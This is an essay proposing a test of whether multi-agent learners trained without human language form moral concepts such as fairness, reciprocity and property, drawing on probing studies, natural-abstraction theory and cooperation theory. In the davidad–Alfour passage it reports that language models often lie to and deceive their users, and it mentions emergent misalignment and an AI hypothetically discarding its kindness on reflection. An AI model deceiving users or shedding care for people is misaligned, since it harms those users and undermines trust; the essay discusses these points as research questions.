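# Would agents trained without human language form moral concepts? Multi-agent learning as a test of whether moral abstractions are natural

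## The proposed test and the ideas behind it

Philosophers disagree about whether moral concepts such as fairness, reciprocity and harm correspond to something in the world or only reflect human habits. Multi-agent learning, in which several AI programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, offers a way to test part of that disagreement. Researchers would let programs that have never processed human language interact for a long time, then search their internal workings for anything that resembles a moral concept.

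Moral concepts do turn up in language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models from four families using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity over scenarios about it and subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios, which gave a direction in the space of the network's activity. These directions separated Reddit posts much as human labellers had. Pushing a model's activity along one of them while it was answering also shifted its moral judgments predictably. Yu and colleagues suggest that a pluralistic moral structure can emerge "from the statistical regularities of language alone".

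However, people wrote that language, and a network will better predict what they write about cheats and bullies if it has a copy of the writers' concepts. One would therefore expect to find a concept of fairness inside a language model equally whether fairness is part of the structure of social life or a human peculiarity, so finding it there does not help decide between the two.

The same problem affects simulations whose agents are language models. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) placed such agents, with varying moral dispositions, in a simulated prehistoric hunter-gatherer society to study how morality evolves. This is a sensible way to study how memory and reasoning affect the outcome, but the agents' weights already encode our moral vocabulary. Even the "bottom-up" approach to machine ethics, which lets a system learn morality instead of giving it rules, has mostly used systems that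 learn from people. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) describes recent systems of this sort as inferring moral preferences from human behaviour or text.

### The steps of the test

A cleaner experiment would take the people out. It has four steps.

1. Start with networks whose weights are random, and give them no human text, no recordings of human play and no human labels.
2. Put several of them in an environment where what one does changes what the others get.
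3. Reward each agent for its own ordinary success, such as food gathered or points scored, with no term for what others receive.
4. After training, search the networks' activity for variables that track morally interesting quantities: whether a division was equal, whether a partner has returned past favours, whether one agent has left another worse off.

The agents pass if such a variable exists, if their behaviour depends on it, and if it reappears when researchers rerun the experiment from different random weights or in a different environment. Cooperative behaviour alone does not count as a pass, since agents can cooperate without relying on such a variable. Researchers have so far run only parts of this experiment.

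The rule about ordinary rewards is easy to break. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), a proposer and a responder divide a sum. Each agent keeps one table of estimates for its payoff and another for fairness, and a weight sets how much fairness counts. At a weight of 0.2 the responder still earned less than the proposer, and at 0.5 the two earned the same. These results give some indication of how much pressure an even split requires, but anyone who searched these agents for a fairness variable would find the one the experimenters had installed.

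### Rewards, policies and dilemmas

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each moment the agent observes some state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that leads from states to actions. Many agents also keep a value estimate, a running guess at the total reward still to come. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent stores such a guess, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s, and corrects it after each step:

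Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the error in the old guess. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Rich environments have far too many states for a table, so a neural network computes the policy and the values instead. The fourth step would examine the inside of that network.

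When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so that environment keeps changing as they improve. The nearest thing to a precedent for the proposed test is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself. Human chess concepts were later found inside it, and Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, cite this as evidence that different minds arrive at similar concepts. But in chess, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The players have nothing to share and owe each other nothing, so there is no reason to expect a concept of fairness to form.

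A social dilemma does give them something to share. Each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts that way. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is A's reward and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
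| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B, so two selfish players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game changes the calculation. If an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and its partner cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, steady cooperation is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 and so on, which comes to 30. Steady defection brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14. Alternating between the two is worth about 26. If the partner always cooperates instead, steady cooperation is still worth 30, but steady defection is worth 50. The best policy therefore depends on whether the partner answers defection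 with defection, so it is useful for an agent that meets both kinds of partner to track which kind it is facing, even if nobody has told it about reciprocity.

The prisoner's dilemma gives agents only two actions and no surroundings to perceive. In a sequential social dilemma, agents move around a simulated landscape, and cooperation is a course of behaviour they have to learn, such as leaving enough of a shared crop to regrow. These richer environments give agents more opportunity to form concepts, but they also give experimenters more ways to mistake something else for a concept.

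### Looking inside the network

A network's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. An internal variable is a quantity that those numbers encode, whether or not anyone designed them to. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activity.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one probe on a language model for each of six moral foundations and compared the directions in which the probes pointed. Each probe is a weighted sum of 2,048 activity values, with the weights adjusted so that the sum is high for sentences about, say, cheating and low for matched neutral sentences. The six directions were distinct but partly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, against 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign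 of the grouping that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other, and attributes the structure to the statistics of the training text. This would fit the suspicion that a language model's moral concepts are a copy, but the support is weak. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the statistical test could not have reached the usual threshold of significance whatever the model contained.

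A probe can succeed even when the network has not learned the concept. With 64 training sentences and 2,048 numbers for each, some weighted sum will almost always separate the two sets, even if the labels are meaningless. Experimenters therefore test a probe on examples that were not used to train it. A careful version of the moral test would also run the same probe on an untrained network, because even a random network preserves much of the information in its input. For example, if the environment shows each agent how much food everyone holds, a probe may recover inequality from the network only because the inputs contain it.

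The test therefore requires that behaviour depend on the variable. In an ablation, the experimenter switches off chosen units of the network, runs the agent again and sees which behaviour suffers. If switching off the units that encode a partner's record makes an agent treat cheats and reliable partners alike, while it still finds food and avoids walls, then the agent was using the record. The steering in the experiments of Yu and colleagues also tests whether behaviour depends on a variable, but it adds activity instead of removing it.

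The test must also establish what the variable represents. On many probes, an agent that encodes "I am about to lose food to this neighbour" will look like one that encodes "this neighbour is treating someone unfairly". A convincing pass would need cases where the victim is a third party whose losses don't affect the agent, because the two encodings differ there.

### What makes an abstraction natural

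The best-developed reason to expect programs trained without human data to form human concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail of a thing and keeps what matters for prediction. To predict how a gearbox will turn, for example, one needs the angle of each gear but not the positions of its atoms. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three parts: for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary much shorter than a full description of the system; these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought; and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

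To test the part about different minds, Wentworth proposes training a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, and then looking for those abstractions in what it has learned. The moral test is similar but harder in one respect, because its abstractions concern how the other learners behave, which nobody can specify before training begins.

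Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. Suppose Alice and Bob both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, and agree on all the probabilities, but explain them by different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the observations carry no further information about each other, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
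- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The standard example of a natural abstraction is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, and detailed measurements of either would be enough to determine it. Once the temperature is known, knowing how the molecules move in one portion doesn't help predict how they move in the other.

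If Λ meets both conditions, it is a function of any hidden variable Bob uses that also accounts for the whole connection between the observations. Anything that can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is information the two share, and Bob's variable contains all the information they share, so it determines Λ. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if each observation alone determines Λ, because Bob is free to use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds when the conditions are met only approximately, which is the realistic case.

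A partner's habit of returning favours might be close to a natural latent. It would be if the habit is all that connects the partner's conduct in one long stretch of play with their conduct in another, and if either stretch is long enough to reveal the habit. Two quite different learners who predict the partner equally well should then both represent the habit in some form. The theorem does not guarantee that such a variable exists in a given environment, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that often none does. It also does not guarantee that Bob's network will store the variable where a simple probe can read it.

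Chan, Lang and Jenner describe the empirical record on shared concepts as mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, but a 2023 study of networks that learned small algebraic tasks found different representations in different runs, even with the same architecture and the same order of data. One training run therefore proves little in either direction. People do not share all their concepts either. *Convergence of abstractions* observes that we agree on "cat" and "pain" but disagree over where blue becomes green and how "freedom" applies to a given case. It is an open question whether "fair" is more like "pain" or "freedom" in this respect.

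Chan, Lang and Jenner also point out that an abstraction can be natural even if some people lack the concept. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from a few examples on a first visit to a cold country. By the same reasoning, if agents that never had anything to divide lacked a concept of fair division, that would not show the concept is unnatural.

### Three claims about value

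Discussions of natural abstractions and human values run together three claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that the things people value are natural abstractions. People care about trees, cars and other people, not the quantum states that compose them, so human values take such objects as inputs. This may well be true, and it would reassure anyone who wants to describe human wishes to a machine. But it doesn't show that moral concepts are natural too, because a mind could share our concept of a child without having any concept of wronging one.

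Another is that any good model of human beings will contain a concept of human morality. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argues that a model of the world with enough predictive power must have human values embedded in it, since it has to predict the people who hold them. He gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent those values in some simple, locatable way. He compares human values to trees, which are also untidy products of evolution but which neural networks represent simply. Language models have since made this claim more plausible. But the claim is about systems that model humans, so it doesn't show that agents would form moral concepts without learning about us. In the same way, a system needs the concept of castling to predict chess players, but that doesn't mean creatures who had never seen chess would think of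 it.

The remaining claim is that morality is itself a natural abstraction. On this view, agents that had never modelled a human being would still form concepts like fairness or harm, because the structure of dealings between agents makes those concepts efficient summaries. Removing the human data tests only this claim, since photographs could be used to test whether "tree" is natural, and a world without people has no human morality to model. A weaker claim is that agents share such concepts because they faced similar pressures, and may lose them when the pressures change. Its proponents call these concepts *convergent* abstractions.

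None of the three implies that an agent with the concept will act on it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a variable that encodes whether a partner answers defection with defection helps an agent cooperate with partners who do and exploit those who don't. Wentworth makes a similar distinction for systems that learn about people. He argues that predicting the world is enough to embed human values in a model, but that someone still has to locate those values and make them the system's goal, which he regards as the hard part. An agent can also cooperate without having the concept. The partner that copies the last move sustains cooperation with a memory of one move and nothing one would want to call a concept. So the test, as stated, is about concepts, and an experimenter who wants to know about motives has to look at what the agents do with those concepts.

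### Moral naturalism and the study of emergent ethics

The philosophical position behind the test is moral naturalism, the view that moral facts exist and are part of the natural world, open to empirical study like facts about health or climate. A naturalist might hold, for instance, that the wrongness of cheating consists in something about its effects on people and their dealings with each other, which observation could in principle reveal. Chan, Lang and Jenner note a resemblance between the natural abstraction hypothesis and the philosophical debate over natural kinds, which are categories that follow real divisions in nature rather than human convention. If learners with no human ancestry or culture kept arriving at the concept of fairness, that would suggest that it follows such a division. Showing that the division is a *moral* fact, one that gives anybody a reason to act, would take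 further argument.

Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo and several colleagues have begun to organise research on ethics that arises among machines, under the name Emergent Machine Ethics. Machine ethics as a field in computer science dates from a symposium in 2005, and its researchers have mostly tried to specify human values formally and verify that a system obeys them. The *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026) describes the newer programme as the study of ethics that emerge from interactions among diverse intelligences, with formal methods as a complement. Research in one of its three branches, Ethics Emergence Dynamics, seeks the conditions under which such ethics converge or diverge, which is close to the question behind the proposed test.

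The workshop took place in Singapore in January 2026 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It received 23 submissions and accepted 11, according to Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*. Their list of themes includes both emergent ethics in multi-agent systems and guidance that humans and AI create together, so the workshop did not exclude human influence. Elizaveta Tennant argued in one of the two invited talks that learning alone cannot produce machine morality, because a system may mimic behaviour without understanding what is morally at stake.

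An essay on the programme goes further than the workshop did by presenting the approach as a test of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The workshop organisers' report instead calls the study of how ethics emerge descriptive and value-neutral, which would allow a researcher to record that a population of machines had settled on a norm without judging whether the norm was right.

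## The case that agents without language would arrive at moral concepts

Most people who expect such agents to form moral concepts argue from cooperation. Agents that share a world face the same few problems, however they are built. Two agents want the same thing, one has to decide whether to trust another to return a favour, or some benefit from joint work without contributing. Each problem has only a few stable solutions, meaning patterns of behaviour that no agent can do better by abandoning on its own. An agent does better if it can predict its neighbours, and it predicts them better if it tracks the variables these solutions depend on, such as who did what for whom or who had something first. Those variables are close to what people call reciprocity and property.

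For example, two agents reach a food patch worth 4 points, and each can fight or yield. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the patch or losing 6 points to injury, so each loses 1 point on average. If only one fights, it gets 4 points and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each gets 2.

Now suppose that everyone fights when first to arrive and yields when second, and that each agent is first half the time. No fights occur, and each agent averages 2 points per meeting. An agent that always fought would get 4 when first and −1 when second, for an average of 1.5. One that always yielded would average 1. Agents therefore score higher by respecting possession, even if they have no notion of a right.

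However, the opposite rule, under which the latecomer fights and the first arrival gives way, is stable for the same reason. To follow either rule, an agent must register who arrived first. The argument from stable solutions therefore gives more support to shared concepts, the subject of the proposed test, than to shared norms.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry developed the most systematic version of the argument, the theory of morality-as-cooperation. It holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in human life. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to identify these problems and derive seven types of cooperation. They predict that people everywhere will regard all seven as morally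 good.

To test this, they used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, and took 60 societies that other scholars had selected to represent the world's regions. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, read the 1,426 that seemed relevant. The three then resolved their disagreements through discussion. This left 962 cases in which a text presented one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

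| Problem | Behaviour that solves it | Cases judged good | Societies (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on genes shared with relatives | Helping kin | 214 | 47 |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Exchange that free riders can exploit | Reciprocating | 151 | 43 |
| Conflict, settled by displays of strength | Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Conflict, settled by deference | Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
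| Conflict over something divisible | Dividing it fairly | 17 | 9 |
| Conflict over something already held | Respecting property | 218 | 54 |

The behaviour counted as good in 961 of the 962 cases. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the owner. Even among the Chuuk, respect for property counted as good in seven other paragraphs.

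This is strong evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit, though the method made favourable results fairly easy to get. Under the coding rules, the phrase "property rights" alone counted as evidence that a society approved of respecting property. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the ethnographers' vocabulary.

Fairness was found in only 9 societies, far fewer than the other values. Curry and colleagues counted it only where dividing something had settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise of sharing, which was common. The third coder had at first included sharing, and the coders' initial agreement on fairness was only 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gaps in the archive also affected the counts, since societies with more paragraphs showed more of the seven values, but they affected every category and so don't explain why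 fairness came last. Curry and colleagues suggest that people in these societies dealt with kin and superiors more often than with mobile strangers of equal status. If so, an experimenter looking for a fairness variable should have agents of equal standing meet often over things they can divide.

The theory also distinguishes reciprocity from fairness, which people conflate in everyday speech. Reciprocity solves repeated prisoner's dilemmas, whereas fairness solves bargaining problems, so an agent could need one concept but not the other. On this account, a fair division is proportional to bargaining power, so it is equal only when the parties have equal power.

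For the question about artificial agents, the main limitation of the study is that all sixty societies are human. If the structure of cooperation produces morality, they should agree, but they should also agree if one species inherited a set of moral dispositions and took them everywhere. Curry and colleagues themselves count evolved instincts among the sources of morality. The mathematics behind the theory does not mention human beings, which is a reason to expect it to apply more widely, but the ethnographic data can't show that it does. (Whether solving such problems is enough to make something *moral* is a further dispute.)

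### Agents with unrelated goals

In *Morality as Cooperation Part II* (2024), DeLesley Hutchins makes the argument without relying on humans. Hutchins imagines selfish agents that want quite different things but can negotiate, in a world where the payoffs resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it if others leave it alone and trade with it. All of the agents therefore have a reason to cooperate, even though they have no goal in common.

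Hutchins defines a moral code as a set of limits on what an agent will do in pursuit of its goals. A code does not tell the agent which action to take, so agents with different aims can follow the same one. He expects them to work towards a shared code in three steps:

1. Each agent judges what others do by whether it is good or bad for itself.
2. It generalises these judgments into simple rules about kinds of action. Killing, for instance, is usually bad for it because killing disrupts trade.
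3. It asks what would happen if everyone were allowed to act that way, and keeps the rules that would generally help agents pursue their goals.

He thinks the result would include freedom to pursue private goals, bans on harm and theft, a commitment to honesty, and punishment for those who break the code. Without punishment, free riders would exploit the code until it collapsed.

The first two steps require only experience and some capacity to generalise, so they seem plausible for agents trained without language. The third is harder, because a selfish agent has no obvious reason to care whether a rule would help everyone. Hutchins answers that others will accept such a rule more readily, but this assumes that agents can state rules and bargain over them, as his agents do. A network that has learned only to move around and gather food may be unable to do either.

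Hutchins acknowledges that thought experiments of this kind can go badly wrong, and proposes real experiments in which an optimisation method searches for the codes that serve agents best. These experiments would show which norms work best, but not whether agents form moral concepts unaided, because someone would first have to write the candidate codes.

A bolder claim, the *convergent morality thesis*, is that a non-negligible fraction of possible minds would want roughly the same things after long and well-informed reflection (sometimes called their extrapolated volition), and that these things would match what we would end up thinking good. The person who proposed it puts its probability at about 75 percent, up from 60 percent two years earlier, but says the figure is not robust.

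The evidence offered for the thesis comes from people. We seem to make moral progress by reflecting, and we are more inclined to move towards than away from the views of clever people who have thought hard about a question, even when those people come from a distant culture. But a sceptic can attribute this agreement to people's tendency to conform to one another, in which case it is weak evidence about societies we have never had contact with.

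A thought experiment more directly relevant to artificial agents involves two societies, one that values only paperclips and one that values only staples. Both would probably come to forbid theft, because people stealing from each other would reduce the production of either good. The ban on theft is *derivable*, meaning that minds can reach it by working out how to live together, whatever they want. The love of paperclips is *underivable*, because such reasoning would never lead a staple-lover to it.

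Agents in the proposed test would be in the same position, with food or points in place of stationery. The experimenter chooses what the agents want, so their wants are not derivable. Any moral concept they formed would have to belong to the derivable part.

No one knows how much of human morality is derivable. The thesis's proponent suspects that it developed largely to help humans reproduce and has since outgrown that purpose. If so, the proponent sees a 40 percent chance that reflective people would reach very different moral views, a 15 percent chance that they would agree on something peculiar to our species, and a 45 percent chance that they would reach something that at least some alien minds would also reach. The overall figure of 75 percent also includes cases where minds keep different values but make a bargain. The test does not depend on these numbers, because it could succeed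 even if only a few moral concepts, such as theft, were derivable.

### What very different minds would call bad

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion about theft through an idea he calls Schelling goodness. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without communicating if they all pick the option they expect the others to find obvious. Two friends who have to meet in Paris but can't phone each other might both go to the Eiffel Tower. Critch imagines asking a vast and varied population of civilisations whether stealing is good or bad, where all of them know that the aim is to give the same answer as the rest.

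Critch argues that the civilisations would settle on "stealing is bad". Any complex system, whether a cell, a computer or a society, has parts that rely on steady supplies, and it works less well if every part must guard its supplies against all the others. Very different minds could find this argument because it is short and general, while the case for "stealing is good" needs contrived circumstances. Each civilisation can notice this difference and expect the others to notice it too, which makes "bad" the obvious choice. Critch claims only that the civilisations could recognise the answer on which the others would converge, not that every civilisation refrains from stealing or even disapproves of it.

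The main objection is that the question may group together acts that some societies would judge separately. A society that robs its neighbours might consider "stealing from us" and "stealing from them" separately, and call the first bad and the second good. Critch replies that groups are themselves members of larger systems, which also do better when their members don't rob each other. That is true, but rules are harder to enforce between groups than within them, so the pressure towards a single concept of theft may be weaker than he suggests. Another critic points out that people who run many AI agents routinely shut one down and reassign its resources without thinking of this as theft. A civilisation organised entirely in this way might never ask whether stealing is good or bad.

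Agents that learn by trial and error cannot reason about what a hypothetical population would say, so most of Critch's argument does not apply to them, though his premise about systems and their parts does. If the agents live in groups, a researcher can also test the objection about outsiders by training a probe on thefts within a group and checking whether it detects thefts from outsiders.

John Wentworth's view is more cautious than any of these. He has said that he is agnostic about whether human values as a whole are a natural abstraction, and that *Alignment By Default* explained this badly. He endorses the narrower claim that the things people value are natural abstractions. His intuition is that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural than "human values" are, but he isn't highly confident of it. He also agrees with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that the human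 versions of these concepts may be specific to a world made up mainly of human minds. He thinks the question is empirical and has to be settled separately for each concept and environment.

### davidad on language models and AlphaZero

The most optimistic recent claim comes from the researcher known as davidad, a programme director at the British research funding agency ARIA. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he says that language models grasped the natural abstraction of what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, whereas earlier models had merely mirrored human values. He compares the newer models to a student who has understood differentiation and still makes mistakes, but different ones, and improves faster with practice.

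Alfour, who runs projects aimed at slowing AI development, thinks that no human or machine has discovered such an abstraction. He argues that if morality were like integration, we would by now have a standard definition of it and known solutions to whole classes of moral problems. davidad answers that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined the integral, and offers the rights to life and property as examples of moral problems that we have largely solved. Alfour replies that the many qualifications on those rights show how little we understand them.

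They also disagree about what the models' behavior shows. Alfour says the models contradict themselves depending on the prompt and often lie. davidad accepts that they often deceive their users, but blames the way developers train them for coding and the hostile instructions many of them receive. A system can have a concept without acting on it, so the lies don't refute him. But if we count good conduct as evidence of the abstraction and always attribute bad conduct to something else, conduct is weak evidence either way.

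davidad's positive evidence is thin. Much of it is the impression he has formed over long conversations with the models, and Alfour warns that anyone who spends that much time with a system will come to agree with it. davidad also cites emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. This suggests that the models have some general variable for good and bad, but they learned from human text, so the variable may be a copy of ours.

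davidad himself thinks that the human text is essential. In Vals and davidad, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), he recalls that around 2012 he was not worried about AI because he expected minds to be drawn towards a common set of values. The success of DeepMind's game-playing programs changed his mind. AlphaZero, which learned without any human language, became his standard example of how strategic and moral ability can come apart. He still describes it as a "cold, non-reflective, amoral optimizer", and considers it crucial that today's leading models processed human literature before they began to optimise for goals. To bring a network from random weights to the same point by reinforcement learning alone would, he says, be almost impossibly hard.

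This is compatible with his belief that goodness does not depend on human minds, because such goodness can exist even if few starting points lead to it. He holds that independent minds would come to agree on principles that value non-coercion, compassion and the relief of suffering, though not on "one man, one vote". His explanation, which he acknowledges resembles Critch's, involves a coalition of civilisations that can never meet but can reason about one another. Holding both beliefs makes his position hard to test, because if agents trained from scratch formed no moral concepts, he could say that they had started in the wrong place.

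AlphaZero is also weak evidence about what such agents would do, because chess involves no partner to trust and nothing to divide. It shows that a system can become a superb strategist without moral concepts when it has no use for them. If the argument from cooperation is right, we should expect that result, but also expect agents that do have a use for moral concepts to form them.

### Predictions for agents without language

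Taken together, these arguments lead to fairly definite expectations about what a researcher would find inside agents trained from random weights on ordinary rewards.

- The concepts should match the problems. Agents that play repeated dilemmas with a mixture of partners should track who reciprocates, and agents that compete for things they can't divide should track who held them first. A fairness variable should appear where agents bargain over divisible goods. Purely competitive games should produce none of these.
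- The same variables should reappear when the researcher changes the random starting weights or the goal. Agents rewarded for collecting one resource should form much the same concepts as agents rewarded for collecting another, as in the case of the paperclips and staples.
- Where agents differ in strength, the variable for fair division should follow bargaining power. A variable that tracked equality regardless of power would be a surprise for Curry's theory.
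- Harm should not form a single moral category. Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn unprovoked attacks, approve of punishment and self-defence, and regard harm in pure competition as neutral. By extension, a network should represent an attack on a cooperative partner differently from the punishment of a cheat, even if the damage is the same. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with their study, suggests instead that hitting someone may be at the core of morality, which would favour a more general harm variable.
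- If Critch is right that the same norms serve systems of every size, a variable for theft should respond to thefts from strangers and other groups as well as to the agent's own losses. This is the least secure of the predictions, because an agent trained only on its own reward has little reason to track what happens to strangers unless it may have to deal with the thief later.

The view would be hard to defend if agents cooperated stably in many different environments but researchers found none of these concepts, using methods that do find other variables, or if each training run produced a different set. Vals and davidad suggest a mixed outcome, in which agents without language become capable strategists but don't develop anything that deserves to be called goodness. That could happen even if every prediction on the list came true, because the predictions are about the agents' concepts,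 not their motives.

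## The case that moral concepts depend on circumstance and history

Charles Darwin thought that the morality of an intelligent social animal would depend on how it lived. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined people growing up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would then consider it their duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin added that such creatures would still have some feeling of right and wrong. In his view, circumstances decide which acts a species condemns, but not whether it condemns any. (The philosopher Sharon Street uses similar reasoning in her evolutionary argument against moral realism.)

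The theory of morality-as-cooperation is consistent with the bees, since animals that live in hives face different problems of cooperation from ours. It is harder to say whether different minds facing the *same* problems would form the same concepts. Nate Soares thinks that kindness, at least, would probably not reappear. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, thinks that different minds often form the same concepts, but may stop agreeing when their construction or the pressures on them change.

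### Substitutes for kindness

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares gives four reasons to reject some people's hope that training several agents together will make them kind. The hope is that there may be few ways for a young mind to succeed among others with their own desires, and that caring about them may be a common one. Some evidence from humans supports this, since sociopathy has not spread through the whole population and people are good at spotting someone who wants a deal but doesn't care about them.

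He begins with the idea that kindness presumably helped our ancestors form alliances and win trust, and so leave more children. Adopting some of another's goals is one way to win trust, but an agent could instead build up a long record of honesty, have a mind that others can easily inspect, or merge with its allies outright. In the proposed test, agents that relied on records of honesty would still need something like a reciprocity variable, because a record only helps if partners keep track of it. Agents that could read each other's plans might cooperate without such a variable, since they would not need to remember anyone's past.

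Soares also argues that many details of human kindness could have been otherwise. Even minds that win trust by adopting each other's goals can differ in how far they adopt them, how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating they notice and how they guard against fakers. He expects a very different mind to differ so much in these details that we would not call the result kindness. This argument applies to concepts as well as motives. Two networks might both have a variable for cheating, but one might count a favour as unreturned after a single round and the other after fifty. They would agree about most partners but disagree about those who are slow to return favours, and whether to say they had the same concept would be partly a matter of choice.

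His third reason is that empathy may depend on how human brains work. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky explain the idea in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who sees a rock land on another person's toe may wince and feel a phantom pain in their own. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the supplement, suggests that our ancestors needed to predict rivals and allies, and could use their own brains as a template because other people's brains were similar. If people model others with the machinery they use to model themselves, imagined pain can easily trigger real pain. An artificial mind might have nothing that corresponds exactly to pain, and might model other minds in a quite different format.

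Soares offers this as an illustration, not as a prediction that AI systems will lack empathy, but researchers could test something close to it. An agent that trains against copies of itself can use its model of itself to predict them. This is harder for an agent whose partners have different architectures. If a variable for harm to others appeared only in the first case, it would seem to depend on similarity between minds.

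The last reason is that kindness may not survive reflection. Suppose an AI system is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, and it notices that it treats people it can't see differently. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to distant people, but it could also discard the kindness. Small differences in how a mind resolves such conflicts could lead to large differences in what it ends up valuing. This may matter a great deal for advanced systems, but it has little bearing on small networks that learn to gather food, because they don't examine their goals.

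The supplement restates the case in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* and compares traits like kindness to swimming, since a submarine moves through water well but does not quite swim. It also names two conditions that may have mattered in human evolution. Our ancestors lived in tribal groups where they had limited ability to deceive each other or to tell how closely they were related. An experimenter can vary both by changing how well agents hide their intentions and how accurately they recognise agents that share their rewards. If moral variables appeared only within a narrow range of these settings, that would be good evidence that they are contingent.

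Without such experiments, the argument is incomplete, because Soares shows that there are alternatives to kindness but not how often a learning process would find them. A commenter who largely agreed with him replied that kindness will not arise by default but still has a basin of attraction, meaning a set of starting points from which a process would end in kindness. The commenter argued that the accidents of our ancestry matter only through the minds they produced, so someone who understood those minds could reproduce their kindness without repeating human evolution. For example, if empathy requires using the same circuits to model others and oneself, engineers could build a system that does so. The commenter also thought that an agent that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to avoid changes to itself that would destroy that value.

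This reply is mainly about building kind machines on purpose. In the proposed test, nobody steers the agents towards kindness, so the size of the basin matters. Researchers could estimate it by training many populations from different starting weights in different environments and counting how many form the concept.

### Sharks, dolphins and shared pressures

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike, although their ancestors were very different. They all needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the physics of moving through water favours a particular body shape. Biologists call this convergent evolution. But the shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the water without one, look very different from sharks.

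Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) applies this reasoning to concepts. Kulveit lists similar aims and a limited range of solutions as conditions for convergence, along with similar pressures and surroundings.

Some pressures affect every learner, because computation always uses resources. Describing an apple atom by atom would take around 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. Kulveit therefore expects aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and the idea of cause. If they live at about our scale in similar surroundings, he also expects them to have categories resembling containers, tools, agents and markets. If they study Earth or learn from human data, he expects them to share our concepts of apples, money and promises. The concept of a promise may therefore need human influence, though Kulveit mentions promises only in passing. Hutchins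 would presumably disagree, since he expects selfish agents that trade with each other to develop a commitment to honesty.

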